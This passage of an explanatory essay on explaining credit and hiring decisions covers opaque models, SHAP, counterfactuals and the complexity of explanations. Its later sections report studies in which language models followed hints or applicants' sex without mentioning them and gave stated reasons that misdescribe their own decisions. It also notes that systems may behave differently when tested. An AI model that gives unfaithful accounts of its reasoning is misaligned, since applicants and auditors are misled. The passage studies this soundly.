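A neural network produces lists like this at every layer. An engineer with the files can read every number in the network, but a large network has too many to work through by hand. Llama 3.1 8B, the small language model used as the judge in the Bitcoin pipeline, has about 8 billion weights and does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token it writes. At two seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 500 years to calculate one token, and the calculation still wouldn't give a reason for it. A small network with a dozen named inputs is easier to explain,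 since an engineer can at least summarise which inputs mattered.

A language model's answers can vary between runs because the software usually picks each token partly by chance. Kroll regards this as a design choice, because engineers can make even a system that needs randomness reproducible. The lender could then reproduce an output in a dispute, but the output would be no easier to explain. Asking the model for its reasons is not a reliable way to explain it either, because those reasons may be plausible without reflecting how the model produced the output.

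Even so, some opaque components produce output that is easy to check. Nobody can say why the extraction model missed one of Nadia's payslips, but anyone who compares its figure of $3,100 with her documents can find the missing $700. The default model's estimate of 6% can't be checked this way, because there is no document to compare it with. For a single applicant, the lender learns only whether she defaulted, and it doesn't learn that if it refuses her the loan.

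### Search steps

A search step finds the stored items most similar to a new one. In the simplest version, k-nearest neighbours, the system then gives the new case the majority label among the k closest cases. If the lender compared Nadia with five similar past borrowers and three had defaulted, it could name all five. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that such a list is of limited use as an explanation when each record has hundreds of features, because it does not show which features made the five records similar to hers or which ones mattered.

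In one example, changing 13 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten 4 makes the system read it as a 9, and a person who looks at those 13 pixels can see why. Systems that fetch passages for a language model use the same kind of search on embeddings, where the equivalent answer would be a handful of unlabelled numbers. The stored collection may also change from week to week, so the lender has to log what the search returned on the day of the decision.

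### Models from outside suppliers

A supplier can make even a simple model impossible to follow by keeping its workings secret. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* notes that companies may do this with a plain decision tree for commercial reasons. The best-known case is COMPAS, which scores defendants from one to ten on how likely they are to commit further crimes. Chesterman recounts that a Wisconsin judge cited these scores in 2013 when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS treats its algorithm as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how it had reached the scores.

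According to the company's manual, the score for violent reoffending comes from an equation that weighs a history of violence and noncompliance against age, age at first arrest and education. This equation may be no harder to follow than a scorecard. But when Loomis appealed, the court was unsure how the tool had used gender.

A customer can still test a secret model by sending it invented cases, if the contract allows this. But a supplier that runs the model on its own computers can replace it without notice, so a test in June may examine a different model from the one that refused somebody in March. A system can also behave differently when it is being tested. Chesterman recalls that Volkswagen wrote code that made its cars appear to pollute less during regulators' tests than in normal use.

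### Interacting agents and human reviewers

When several language-model agents share a task, a person can find it much harder to tell which message settled the outcome than to read the messages, because each agent responds to what the others wrote. Each message may look sensible on its own. Chance variation also accumulates across steps. If a case passes through ten steps that vary independently, and each would come out the same way on a re-run 95% of the time, all ten would come out the same only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A single re-run that ends differently is therefore weak evidence about the original case.

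A human reviewer can at least explain a refusal and respond when the applicant objects. But nobody can check the explanation against a record of the reviewer's thinking, and reviewers may lean on a computer's score without noticing. The law tolerates some human opacity. Chesterman gives the example of juries, which don't give reasons for their verdicts, although a judge can often set aside a verdict that no reasonable jury could have reached.

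A model is in one respect easier to examine than a person, because an auditor can run a hiring model again with only the applicant's sex changed. An employer who prefers a man to a woman is unlikely to admit to bias and may be unaware of it. The auditor then has to compare the files of similar applicants, which can reveal a pattern but seldom the reason for any one decision.

### The inventory

| Component | What a person can do | Main obstacle |
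|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and cut-offs | Follow step by step | No record of why the number is what it is |
| Scorecards and small trees | Follow step by step | Reasons for the points lie in past data |
| Boosted ensembles | Only summarise | Number of steps; interactions |
| Search over named features | Only summarise | Too many features to compare |
| Small neural networks with named inputs | Only summarise | Interactions |
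| Learned representations, and search over them | Only test | Features without names |
| Large neural networks | Only test | Number of steps; features without names |
| Language models | Only test | The same, plus randomness and updates |
| Suppliers' secret models | Only test, until the supplier discloses more | Secrecy; unannounced updates |
| Interacting agents | Only test | Interactions; randomness |
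| Human reviewers | Only test, and question | No record of their reasoning |

The verdicts describe what a person with normal access can do today. Those in the first two rows depend on the lender disclosing the rule, which it has not done for Nadia's override.

### How hard is it to compute an explanation?

Computer scientists compare models more exactly by defining a kind of explanation and asking how long a computer needs to find it. The kind they have studied most is the sufficient reason, a set of inputs that guarantees the output. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hypothetical journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of everything else in it.

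Write f for the model, x for the applicant's inputs and S for a set of those inputs. S is a sufficient reason if

f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible z

A set of inputs S is a sufficient reason if the output stays the same when those inputs keep the applicant's values and the rest take any values z. For the lender's whole pipeline before any review, Nadia's fraud score of 0.93 is a sufficient reason on its own.

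Smaller sets of inputs make better explanations, and for a scorecard the smallest set that guarantees the decision is easy to find. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores 10 points or more, and each line of the scorecard gives either its full points or none. An applicant has 6 points for a recent default, 5 for high debts, 2 for a new job and 1 for a recent move. We add the lines from largest to smallest until the total reaches 10. The default alone does not guarantee refusal, because the other lines could all fall to zero. The default and the debts total 11, so together they do. Barceló and colleagues prove that this ranking method works for any weighted sum of yes/no inputs.

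Ranking inputs by importance fails for a decision tree, because the importance of one input depends on the others. For example, a tree might refuse anyone with a fraud flag, and anyone with both low income and high debts. If an applicant has all three, a computer could drop one input at a time and check whether the rest still guarantee refusal. If it drops the fraud flag first, it ends up with low income and high debts. That set is irreducible, since removing either input breaks the guarantee, but the fraud flag alone would have been a smaller set. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that a computer can always find an irreducible set for a tree quickly. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is NP-complete.

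A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed answer quickly and a quick method for solving it could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. "Quick" means in polynomial time, where the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, and this open question is called P versus NP.

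For a neural network, even checking whether a proposed set of inputs is enough to fix the output is hard. If the set leaves 30 yes/no inputs free, they have more than a billion combinations, and the computer must establish that none of them changes the output. This problem is coNP-complete, meaning that one counterexample quickly proves the set insufficient, but there may be no short proof that a set is sufficient. Finding the smallest sufficient set requires searching among candidates that each need this check, which puts the problem in a class called Σ₂ᵖ that most researchers believe is harder still.

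Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) show in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that an ensemble of trees is as hard to explain as a neural network by this measure.

| Model | Check a proposed set | Find the smallest set | Find the fewest changes that alter the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| One decision tree | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial |
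| Ensemble of trees | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

The last column covers counterfactual explanations, such as the one Nadia would want. If P equals NP, every problem in the table can be solved in polynomial time. Otherwise, no method can be fast for every model in the hard rows.

Bassan and colleagues prove that ensembles stay hard to explain even when each tree has a small fixed size, as long as the number of trees can grow. Limiting the number of trees helps, because for any fixed number a computer can check a set or find the fewest changes in polynomial time. The methods take on the order of mᵏ steps for k trees with m leaves each, which is about 262,000 steps for three trees with 64 leaves but far too many for a thousand trees. Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest using a few deep trees rather than many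 shallow ones. Even two weighted sums that vote together are hard to explain, although each alone is easy.

#### Worst cases and ordinary cases

These results all concern the worst case, which Barceló and colleagues list among the limitations of their work. A problem can be hard for some models and easy for most of those lenders use. In practice, researchers translate the model into logical constraints and give them to a general-purpose solver. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains, finding an irreducible set then takes about one solver query per input, while finding the smallest set needs a more elaborate search.

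This works well for boosted ensembles. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports 3,755 queries to models built with XGBoost, a popular program for boosting. A guaranteed explanation took 1.5 seconds to find on average and named about nine inputs, and no run reached the five-minute limit. These explanations may not be the smallest possible, but an applicant could read a list of nine inputs.

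Neural networks are much harder to handle. For one speed test, *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) used a network with two layers of 50 units to reduce the number of runs that timed out. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method that uses somewhat cruder bounds on what the network can do. On four small image networks, it took between 5 and 9 seconds, compared with 14 to 185 for the best earlier method. The paper still describes exact methods as intractable for realistic networks. The new method's guarantees cover only slight changes to each pixel, so they are weaker than the one in the journal example.

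Even when an explanation can be computed, it may not help a person understand the decision. For one of the networks that read handwritten digits, the faster method's explanations contained 122 pixels on average. Keeping those pixels unchanged guarantees the same output, but few people would accept them as a reason.

One response is to accept a probabilistic explanation, such as a set of inputs that keeps the output the same 95% of the time. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews why such a set is harder to compute. Suppose the lender refuses 95% of applicants with low incomes but only 80% of those with low incomes and long employment. For a refused applicant with both, adding long employment to the explanation lowers its reliability from 95% to 80%. Dropping inputs one at a time therefore no longer works, and finding even an irreducible set becomes NP-hard for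 a single decision tree.

The same paper shows that a computer can explain the whole model in polynomial time, even for a neural network, by finding an irreducible set of inputs that is enough on average across a fixed set of example cases. The problem is still NP-hard for a single case. By this measure, the auditor's question about all applicants is, surprisingly, easier to answer than Nadia's question about herself.

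A single decision can also have many guaranteed explanations. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that one decision by one tree can have exponentially many smallest sufficient reasons, and finds that a decision's sufficient reasons can differ greatly. A lender could therefore choose the reason that reflects best on it and still be telling the truth.

### Does "cannot" mean cannot?

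Chesterman divides opaque systems much as Burrell did, and would have courts deal with secrecy and experts deal with technical complexity. But Chesterman calls some systems built on large neural networks "naturally opaque" and holds that nobody can explain them in a way that humans can comprehend. The example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its programmers could not explain. For such systems, society can look for new forms of explanation, accept unexplained decisions, or keep machines out of some decisions. Chesterman finds unexplained results acceptable in medicine, where regulators approve drugs based on trials without always knowing how the drugs work, but not in court judgments, because their legitimacy depends on public reasons.

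Kroll thinks that calling a system inscrutable is a category error. People chose its purpose, built it, judged it good enough and put it to use, and others can examine each of those steps. They can also measure its inputs, outputs and effects on people. Kroll imagines a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers because people with high incomes tend to dress well. A reviewer could reject it without tracing its weights, since dressing well does not make anyone creditworthy. On this view, a lender that cannot say why it trusts its model has failed at its job, however complex the model is.

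Kroll's argument shows that a lender can always be held accountable for some aspects of its system. The lender can explain what the default model is for, why it chose that model over a simpler one, how often the estimates prove right and who set the limit at 8%. None of this explains to Nadia how the model reached 6%. Kroll concedes that the mechanisms of learned models are generally hard to understand and that audits are not guaranteed to uncover them. Kroll would prefer policy to require evidence about design and testing rather than an explanation of every output.

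Chesterman shows that disclosure and expertise can both fail to produce a readable account of a large network. The claim that such an account is impossible is stronger, and AlphaGo does not support it. Lee said the program played a move in their first game that no human would have played, and it later became clear that this move had prepared its victory. That explains what the move achieved, but not how the network found it. The complexity results do not prove impossibility either, because they measure computing time rather than human understanding.

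Sarkar's *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* makes the more cautious claim that we may not be able to expect an explanation for every prediction of a very large model. This fits the evidence better. A lender that says a component "cannot be explained" should therefore say what it cannot provide. For Nadia's 6%, it can provide the model's purpose, its track record, a summary of the main inputs and the estimate she would have had with the missing $700, but it has no complete account of the calculation that is short enough for her to read.

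## Can a score be explained after it has been produced?

The lender cannot give Nadia the whole calculation behind her 6%, but it can use a separate method to produce an after-the-fact explanation. Three kinds are common for boosted ensembles. LIME approximates the model for cases similar to one applicant's, SHAP divides a score among the inputs, and a counterfactual explanation names a change that would reverse the decision. These explanations matter less to Nadia, who was refused because of the fraud override, than to applicants refused because of the default model's estimate. A US lender must give those applicants its principal reasons.

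### How the three methods work

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs them through the model, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the applicant. For Nadia, the fitted sum might show that each extra $100 of monthly income lowers her estimate by about 0.14 points. But each tree only checks whether an input is above or below a cut-off, so the model's output moves in steps, and the fitted sum depends on how widely the copies vary. If they vary her income by only $20, they may cross no cut-off, and income will appear not to matter.

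SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses the formula that divided a decision among the components of a pipeline, but applies it to the inputs of one model. It compares the applicant, x, with a reference, r, which may be a real person, an average or a whole sample of people. Let v(S) be the change in the score when the inputs in a set S take the applicant's values and the rest keep the reference's values:

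v(S) = f(x_S ; r_rest) − f(r)

An input's share is the average change in the score when that input switches from the reference's value to the applicant's. The shares add up to f(x) − f(r), the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's.

Calculating this directly takes one run of the model for every subset of inputs, or more than 10²⁶ runs for a model with 87 inputs. Faster programs use the structure of the trees. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to practice among US lenders, notes that lenders with boosted models often choose a slower version of these programs because research suggests it is more accurate. Grouping the inputs also reduces the number of runs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) sorts the inputs in a credit record into six groups, so an exact calculation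 takes only 64 runs for each reference. Grouping also avoids impossible records, such as one that combines the applicant's credit limit with the reference's balance and a percentage that fits neither.

To produce a counterfactual explanation, a program looks for a record close to the applicant's that the model would approve. Some programs search for the cut-offs in the model's decision trees that the applicant would have to cross. Others find an applicant whom the model accepts and copy the values that differ into a copy of the original applicant's record.

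### The reference applicant can change the answer

Suppose a lender gives 2 risk points for every 10% of available credit that an applicant uses, plus 3 for every recent enquiry, meaning a check of the credit record by a lender. It refuses anyone who scores above 20. One applicant uses 80% and has 4 enquiries, which makes 28 points and a refusal. The lender can compare this applicant with either of two people it approved:

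| | Credit used | Enquiries | Score | Difference due to credit use | Difference due to enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 80% | 4 | 28 | | |
| First approved applicant | 20% | 3 | 13 | 12 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Second approved applicant | 75% | 0 | 15 | 1 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

The main reason for the refusal is credit use in the first comparison and enquiries in the second. Anyone can follow this model, and the arithmetic is right both times. The reasons differ because the question "Why did I score 28?" does not specify whom the applicant is being compared with.

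Counterfactual explanations can be ambiguous too. This applicant has to lower their score by 8 points, and could do it either by cutting credit use to 40% or by having three fewer enquiries.

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the choice of reference group changes the leading reason for a refusal in a more realistic model. They trained a boosted ensemble on simulated credit records, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants, and explained 400 refusals in each of five repeats. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen first at random and then for their similarity to the applicant. Switching from random to similar people changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants.

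The largest shift was for an applicant who had one account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The random group also used 53% of their credit on average, but only about half of them had ever paid late. Compared with that group, late payment contributed 1.87 to a score gap of 1.76 (more than the whole gap, because other parts of the record were in the applicant's favour), and credit use contributed −0.07. Everybody in the similar group had paid late, but they used only 27% of their credit. Compared with them, credit use contributed 1.14 to a gap of 1.75, and late payment only 0.61.

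Sudjianto and Burakov leave the choice of group to the lender as a matter of policy. The lender might be tempted to pick whichever group yields the less embarrassing reason, so it should fix its rule for choosing references before it sees the cases, and disclose the rule.

The right reference also depends on the purpose. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compares each candidate with the group the employer's system favours, such as men, instead of with the average candidate. An auditor who suspects discrimination wants to know whether the system would have treated this person better as a member of that group.

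### Methods that disagree about the same case

Different methods can also give different explanations of the same applicant's score. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work.

Some of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. Say a model adds a 10-point penalty once credit use passes 30%, and the applicant is at 80%. If LIME's altered copies range from 70% to 90%, credit use will seem to have no effect. SHAP, with a reference at 20%, will assign it all 10 points. Both results are correct, because a small cut in credit use would not change the score and a large one would remove the penalty. But an applicant who received only the LIME explanation would be misled into thinking that credit use didn't matter.

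One response is to train models so that the explanation methods agree more often. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to control how much the methods disagree. This may make explanations easier to use, but two methods can agree and both be misleading, so agreement alone is weak evidence that either is faithful.

### What a Shapley value cannot predict

A positive share does not necessarily mean that raising the input would raise the score, though people often assume it does. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average reference score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share depends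 only on its own effect.

In a model whose only input is credit use, an applicant who uses 50% of their credit scores 28, and the reference, at 10%, scores 13. Completeness requires the inputs' shares to add up to the difference between the two scores, so credit use gets a share of 15. The score could still be rising at 50%, or it could have peaked at 40% and be falling. The share is 15 in both cases, so it doesn't show the applicant whether using slightly less credit would raise or lower their score.

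The theorem generalises this. Imagine a rule that looks only at the shares and guesses which of two behaviours a model has near the applicant, such as "rising" or "falling". Let specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity its worst-case chance when the second is. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip does equally well, scoring 0.5 on each. For any behaviour near the applicant and any desired share, the proof builds a model that has both by adjusting the output far from the applicant, where the reference lies.

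Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, sampled 20 test cases from each, and used explanation methods to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. They checked the predictions by running the network on 20 slightly altered copies of each case. SHAP came close to random guessing. LIME and two methods that measure the local slope sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method did about as well as chance.

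The result does not apply to models that are plain weighted sums, where SHAP is right about the direction. Bilodeau and colleagues did not test boosted ensembles, and their theorem is stated for models that can draw sloping lines, while an ensemble's output changes in steps. This gives a lender little reassurance, because the single-input example works just as well with steps. To find out what a change would do, they recommend making the change and running the model again.

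*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that assigning shares of a score to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features include one correlated group. It also proves that assigning shares to groups of features can succeed where this fails, which supports grouping related parts of a credit record.

### Retraining the model

A lender that retrains a tree-based model on the same data will get slightly different trees and perhaps different explanations. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, tested this with records of 30,000 credit-card accounts in Taiwan. They trained 100 boosted models, changing only the seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. The models were almost equally accurate. For each one, Lin and Wang ranked 79 features by their total SHAP values over all accounts.

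The top and bottom of the ranking hardly changed between models. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. But one feature in the middle, whether a customer was carrying a balance in August 2005, took 25 different ranks between 15th and 61st. A lender that looked only at the overall agreement among the rankings, which was 0.9775 on a scale from 0 to 1, would miss this variation.

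Lin and Wang ranked features for the whole portfolio and did not examine the reasons given to individual applicants. They also split each month's payment status into a separate feature for every possible value, which spreads one piece of information over many columns and probably makes the ranks less stable. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation is more relevant to refusals. In it, the leading reason depended far more on the lender's choice of reference applicants than on its choice of software. When they refitted the model with two other boosting programs and kept the reference applicants fixed, the leading reason stayed the same for 94% to 97% of applicants.

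### What a reason for refusal has to get right

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo, 2022) proposes a way to use Shapley values in refusal notices. The lender groups related inputs, divides the score difference between the applicant and an approved reference among the groups, and names the groups with the largest shares.

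The lender needs a test to know whether the resulting notice is faithful, but the available tests conflict. For example, an applicant might have a late payment, a past bankruptcy and high credit use. The model adds 10 points for a late payment, a bankruptcy or both, and 4 points for high credit use. One explanation is the late payment, and another is the high credit use.

- A sufficiency test keeps the named input and resets the others to harmless values. The late payment alone still brings 10 points and credit use only 4, so the first explanation wins.
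- A comprehensiveness test resets the named input and keeps the others. Resetting the late payment changes nothing, because the bankruptcy still brings the 10 points, while resetting credit use removes 4. The second explanation wins.

A third test, infidelity, measures how well the shares predict changes in the score across many alterations of the record. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of these three tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that more accurate measurement would not remove the conflict. An explanation is faithful if what it says about the model is true, but "late payment" could mean either that the late payment was enough for the refusal or that the refusal depended on it. Somebody has to decide which meaning a notice should convey, and the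 purpose of the notice should guide that decision.

Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of a credit refusal notice largely determines which reference to use. The notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and it should show where they fell short. Both aims favour a reference that scores just high enough for approval over an outstanding applicant. The Wells Fargo method allows this, although its illustrative example uses a profile better than that of most applicants on every input. US guidance also allows a comparison with people at or slightly above the passing score, but it accepts the average of all applicants too.

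Interactions between inputs are harder to explain. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 by themselves, and enquiries add 2.5. Credit use adds 0 if it switches before credit history and 4 if it switches after, so its Shapley share is the average, 2. Credit history also gets 2. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore name late payments and enquiries. If the credit-use figure were a mistake in the record, correcting it alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

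Ranking reasons by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in the earlier one. When a person has both a late payment and a bankruptcy, changing only one of them leaves the 10 points in place, so neither would appear on the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open.

FinRegLab describes a check that would at least reveal the problem. The lender takes a refused applicant's record, replaces all the values behind one stated reason with those of a randomly chosen excellent applicant, and scores the record again. The score should improve and the reason should drop down the list. The lender then does the same for reasons left off the notice, to see whether any of them would improve the score more, as credit use would in the example. FinRegLab concedes the check is imperfect, because several inputs may express the same risk.

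Grouping related reasons also needs care, because a group's share can be calculated in two ways. FinRegLab describes an applicant whose four largest shares, 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15, all concern late card payments. Without grouping, a four-reason notice would list late payments four times and omit a recent bankruptcy. FinRegLab adds the shares together to get 0.7 for late payments, and regards the sum as valid. But Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the sum generally differs from the share the group would get if the software treated it as a single input. Suppose a penalty of 6 applies only when an applicant has two kinds of late payment and high credit use. Each of the three factors gets 2, so the late payments sum to 4. If the late payments are treated as one input, the penalty is split between two inputs and they get 3. A lender should choose one calculation and use it consistently.

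Even when each input's share of a score is calculated correctly, the written explanation can be false. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models turn SHAP values into explanations for people with unfavourable predictions, using 100 cases from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. The language models made plausible but false statements, and some social groups received more of them because certain values in their records tended to trigger such errors. When the prompt disclosed traits such as sex or race, some groups also got less explanation or a more negative tone. Using a more accurate language model removed the disparity in false statements, and withholding those traits mostly removed the disparities in amount of explanation and tone.

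### Which uses survive

The best defence of these methods is that the calculation can be exact once the lender has fixed the question and declared the reference. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (Luzio, 2026) shows this for boosted ensembles of trees. To compare a refused applicant with an accepted one, the software takes the number each tree adds to one person's score and subtracts it from the number the same tree adds to the other's. The difference is zero for any tree in which both people reach the same endpoint, and the differences across all the trees add up to the gap between the two scores. The software then assigns each difference to the input at which the two people's paths through that tree first separated.

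In one of Luzio's cases, from a well-known home-equity credit dataset, the gap was 2.734, and heavy use of existing credit accounted for 2.260 of it across 75 of the 300 trees. In 2,060 such comparisons, a checker given only the table of contributions recovered the gap to within rounding error. An auditor could therefore verify a lender's arithmetic without access to its model, but nobody has yet tested whether this helps auditors in practice.

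The same case shows the limits of the exact figure. Changing credit use alone would have moved the score by 1.110, about half of what credit use contributed to the gap. The comparison also implied that the applicant should raise the average age of their accounts from 38 months to 74, which would mean having opened them three years earlier.

Such impossible advice is common. Luzio tested several counterfactual methods on two credit datasets and one income dataset, then disallowed changes that people cannot make, such as to their age or to settled debts. The share of recommendations that would still have won approval fell from 99% to 41% for NICE, the strongest existing method, and from 99% to 57% for Luzio's own method. Luzio considers 57% too low for deployment. NICE did badly because it changes very few inputs, a quality researchers usually reward, so removing one impossible change often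 left almost nothing of the recommendation.

For refusal notices, Shapley values remain a reasonable choice if the lender declares a reference near the approval line, groups related inputs and checks the reasons by substitution. Some lenders used to train a simple regression to imitate their whole model and then explained the regression, but FinRegLab reports wide agreement that this is too inaccurate for notices. LIME also explains an imitation, though one fitted around a single applicant, so it is better suited to an engineer's first look at the model.

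Engineers and auditors can use SHAP to find inputs worth investigating, such as a feature that ranks high but should not matter. However, a SHAP value of zero does not prove that a feature has no effect, since the score may still change when an auditor changes that feature.

Counterfactual advice is useful when the lender has run the changed record through the model and the applicant can make the change. The lender can tell the applicant with 28 points to cut credit use to 40%, and one more run confirms that this gives a score of 20, which passes. The lender should date the advice, because it may stop being true once the lender retrains the model or changes the limit.

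## Can a language model's decision be explained by what it says or by what is inside it?

The explanation methods for the default model work on records with named inputs, such as income or credit use. A language model reads free text, which has no fixed list of inputs to divide a score among. But a language model can give a reason in words, and engineers can examine the numbers inside it.

Suppose Nadia closes the shared account and applies again. The lender has since replaced the clerk with a language model, which reads the whole file, approves or refuses the loan, and writes down why. It refuses her loan and writes that she has held her jobs for less than a year. This is a stated reason, the reason a language model gives in words for its own output. Unlike the letter model, which explained a refusal it had no part in, the reviewing model made the decision it explains, but its stated reason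 may still be wrong.

### How to test a stated reason

To test the reason, the lender can change the start dates in the file so that Nadia has held both jobs for four years, leave everything else alone, and run the model again. If the model now approves her, the job dates mattered. The lender then restores the dates and changes something the model did not mention, such as her postcode. If the decision changes, the stated reason left out a factor that mattered. Because a language model's answers vary, the lender has to run each version several times. A drop from 20 refusals in 20 runs to 3 is a clear effect, while a drop from 18 to 16 could be chance.

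An unchanged decision is harder to interpret, because her debts might also have been enough for a refusal, as when both of the lender's rules fired.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that did not. The judge in the Bitcoin pipeline gave unsound explanations when it quoted clauses about the wrong kind of laundering. Luo and colleagues reproduce an older example of incomplete explanations, in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman by 74% to 26%. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' sexes, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, by 70% to 30%. Its explanations mentioned skills and age but never gave sex as a reason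 in 100 trials.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem by finding that social stereotypes sometimes influenced models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that even the best reasoning models of the time often followed hints in a prompt without citing them in their reasoning.

Luo and colleagues tested similar hints on two small models from 2026. They added a remark such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options" to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. After an adjustment for chance, the explanations mentioned the hint in 22.5% of these cases for one model and 12.0% for the other. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion did not make their explanations more likely to mention the hint. When the hint still changed the answer, the explanations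 mentioned it 1.9% of the time for one model and never for the other.

They propose changing the decision to fit the explanation. A second model deletes every fact that the explanation did not credit, and the first model then answers the shortened question from scratch. The correlation between each fact's effect on the answer and how often the explanation credited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for the other. This method suits facts that should not count, such as a nurse's sex. It is riskier for loans, because if the explanation credited only Nadia's job dates, the first model would make its second decision without her income.

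### Supplying what the model found missing

Language models often say they rejected an option because it lacks something. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such reasons by supplying the missing fact. The "candidates" are answer options in a quiz, not job applicants.

Rastogi asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two films had the director who died later, and gave it short profiles of six films. The model ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving 2010 as the year of death and asked again. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile changed nothing. Adding either sentence to the profile of a film the model had not mentioned also had no effect.

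The results across all the questions were mixed. Each pair in the table gives the number of questions where only the first edit moved the model's choice to the edited option, followed by the number where only the second edit did.

| Edits compared | Three models, four options | Three other models, four options | First three models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, in the rejected option's profile | 25 to 7 | 10 to 6 | 32 to 15 |
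| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, in an unmentioned option's profile | 17 to 6 | 13 to 4 | 22 to 5 |
| Irrelevant sentence, in the rejected option's profile or an unmentioned one's | 19 to 9 | 11 to 9 | 36 to 9 |

The missing fact did better than the irrelevant sentence in all six comparisons, but only two differences, 25 to 7 and 22 to 5, were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The second depended on one model. In the 25-to-7 comparison, the two sentences had the same result on about 350 other questions.

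The clearest result, 36 to 9, came from adding an irrelevant sentence, so it does not concern the content of the model's reason. The sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi put it in the profile of the option the model had named and rejected than in the profile of the unmentioned option. Before any edit, the rejected option had about twice the probability of the unmentioned one, so a small increase may have been enough for the model to choose it. Rastogi's further checks could neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. An auditor who edits Nadia's job dates should therefore also make an irrelevant edit nearby, to see whether any change to that part of the file would have had the same effect.

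Some stated reasons can be shown to be false without running the model again. In what was apparently a pilot with 40 questions, about 32% of the specific complaints were that a profile lacked something it contained. A lender can catch such errors by comparing the reason with the file. For example, if Nadia's payslips go back three years, the reason for refusing her is false.

The test can also go wrong. Rastogi's program for reading the models' answers at first mistook a rejected option for the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked. If uncorrected, this error would have produced two more significant results. The six models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better. Rastogi also accepts that a model may switch for other reasons, such as the new sentence drawing attention to an option. People have a similar weakness. In an experiment that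 Rastogi cites, researchers asked people to choose a face and then handed them a different one. At most 26% noticed, and the others gave reasons for choosing the face they had been handed.

### Comparing the named reason with the pattern of choices

A lender could also infer from many decisions which factors influence the model, and compare them with the reasons it gives. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) did this with choices between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model had to choose one and name the attribute that mattered most.

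Freedman and Toni used 400 such problems to fit a formula to each model's choices:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

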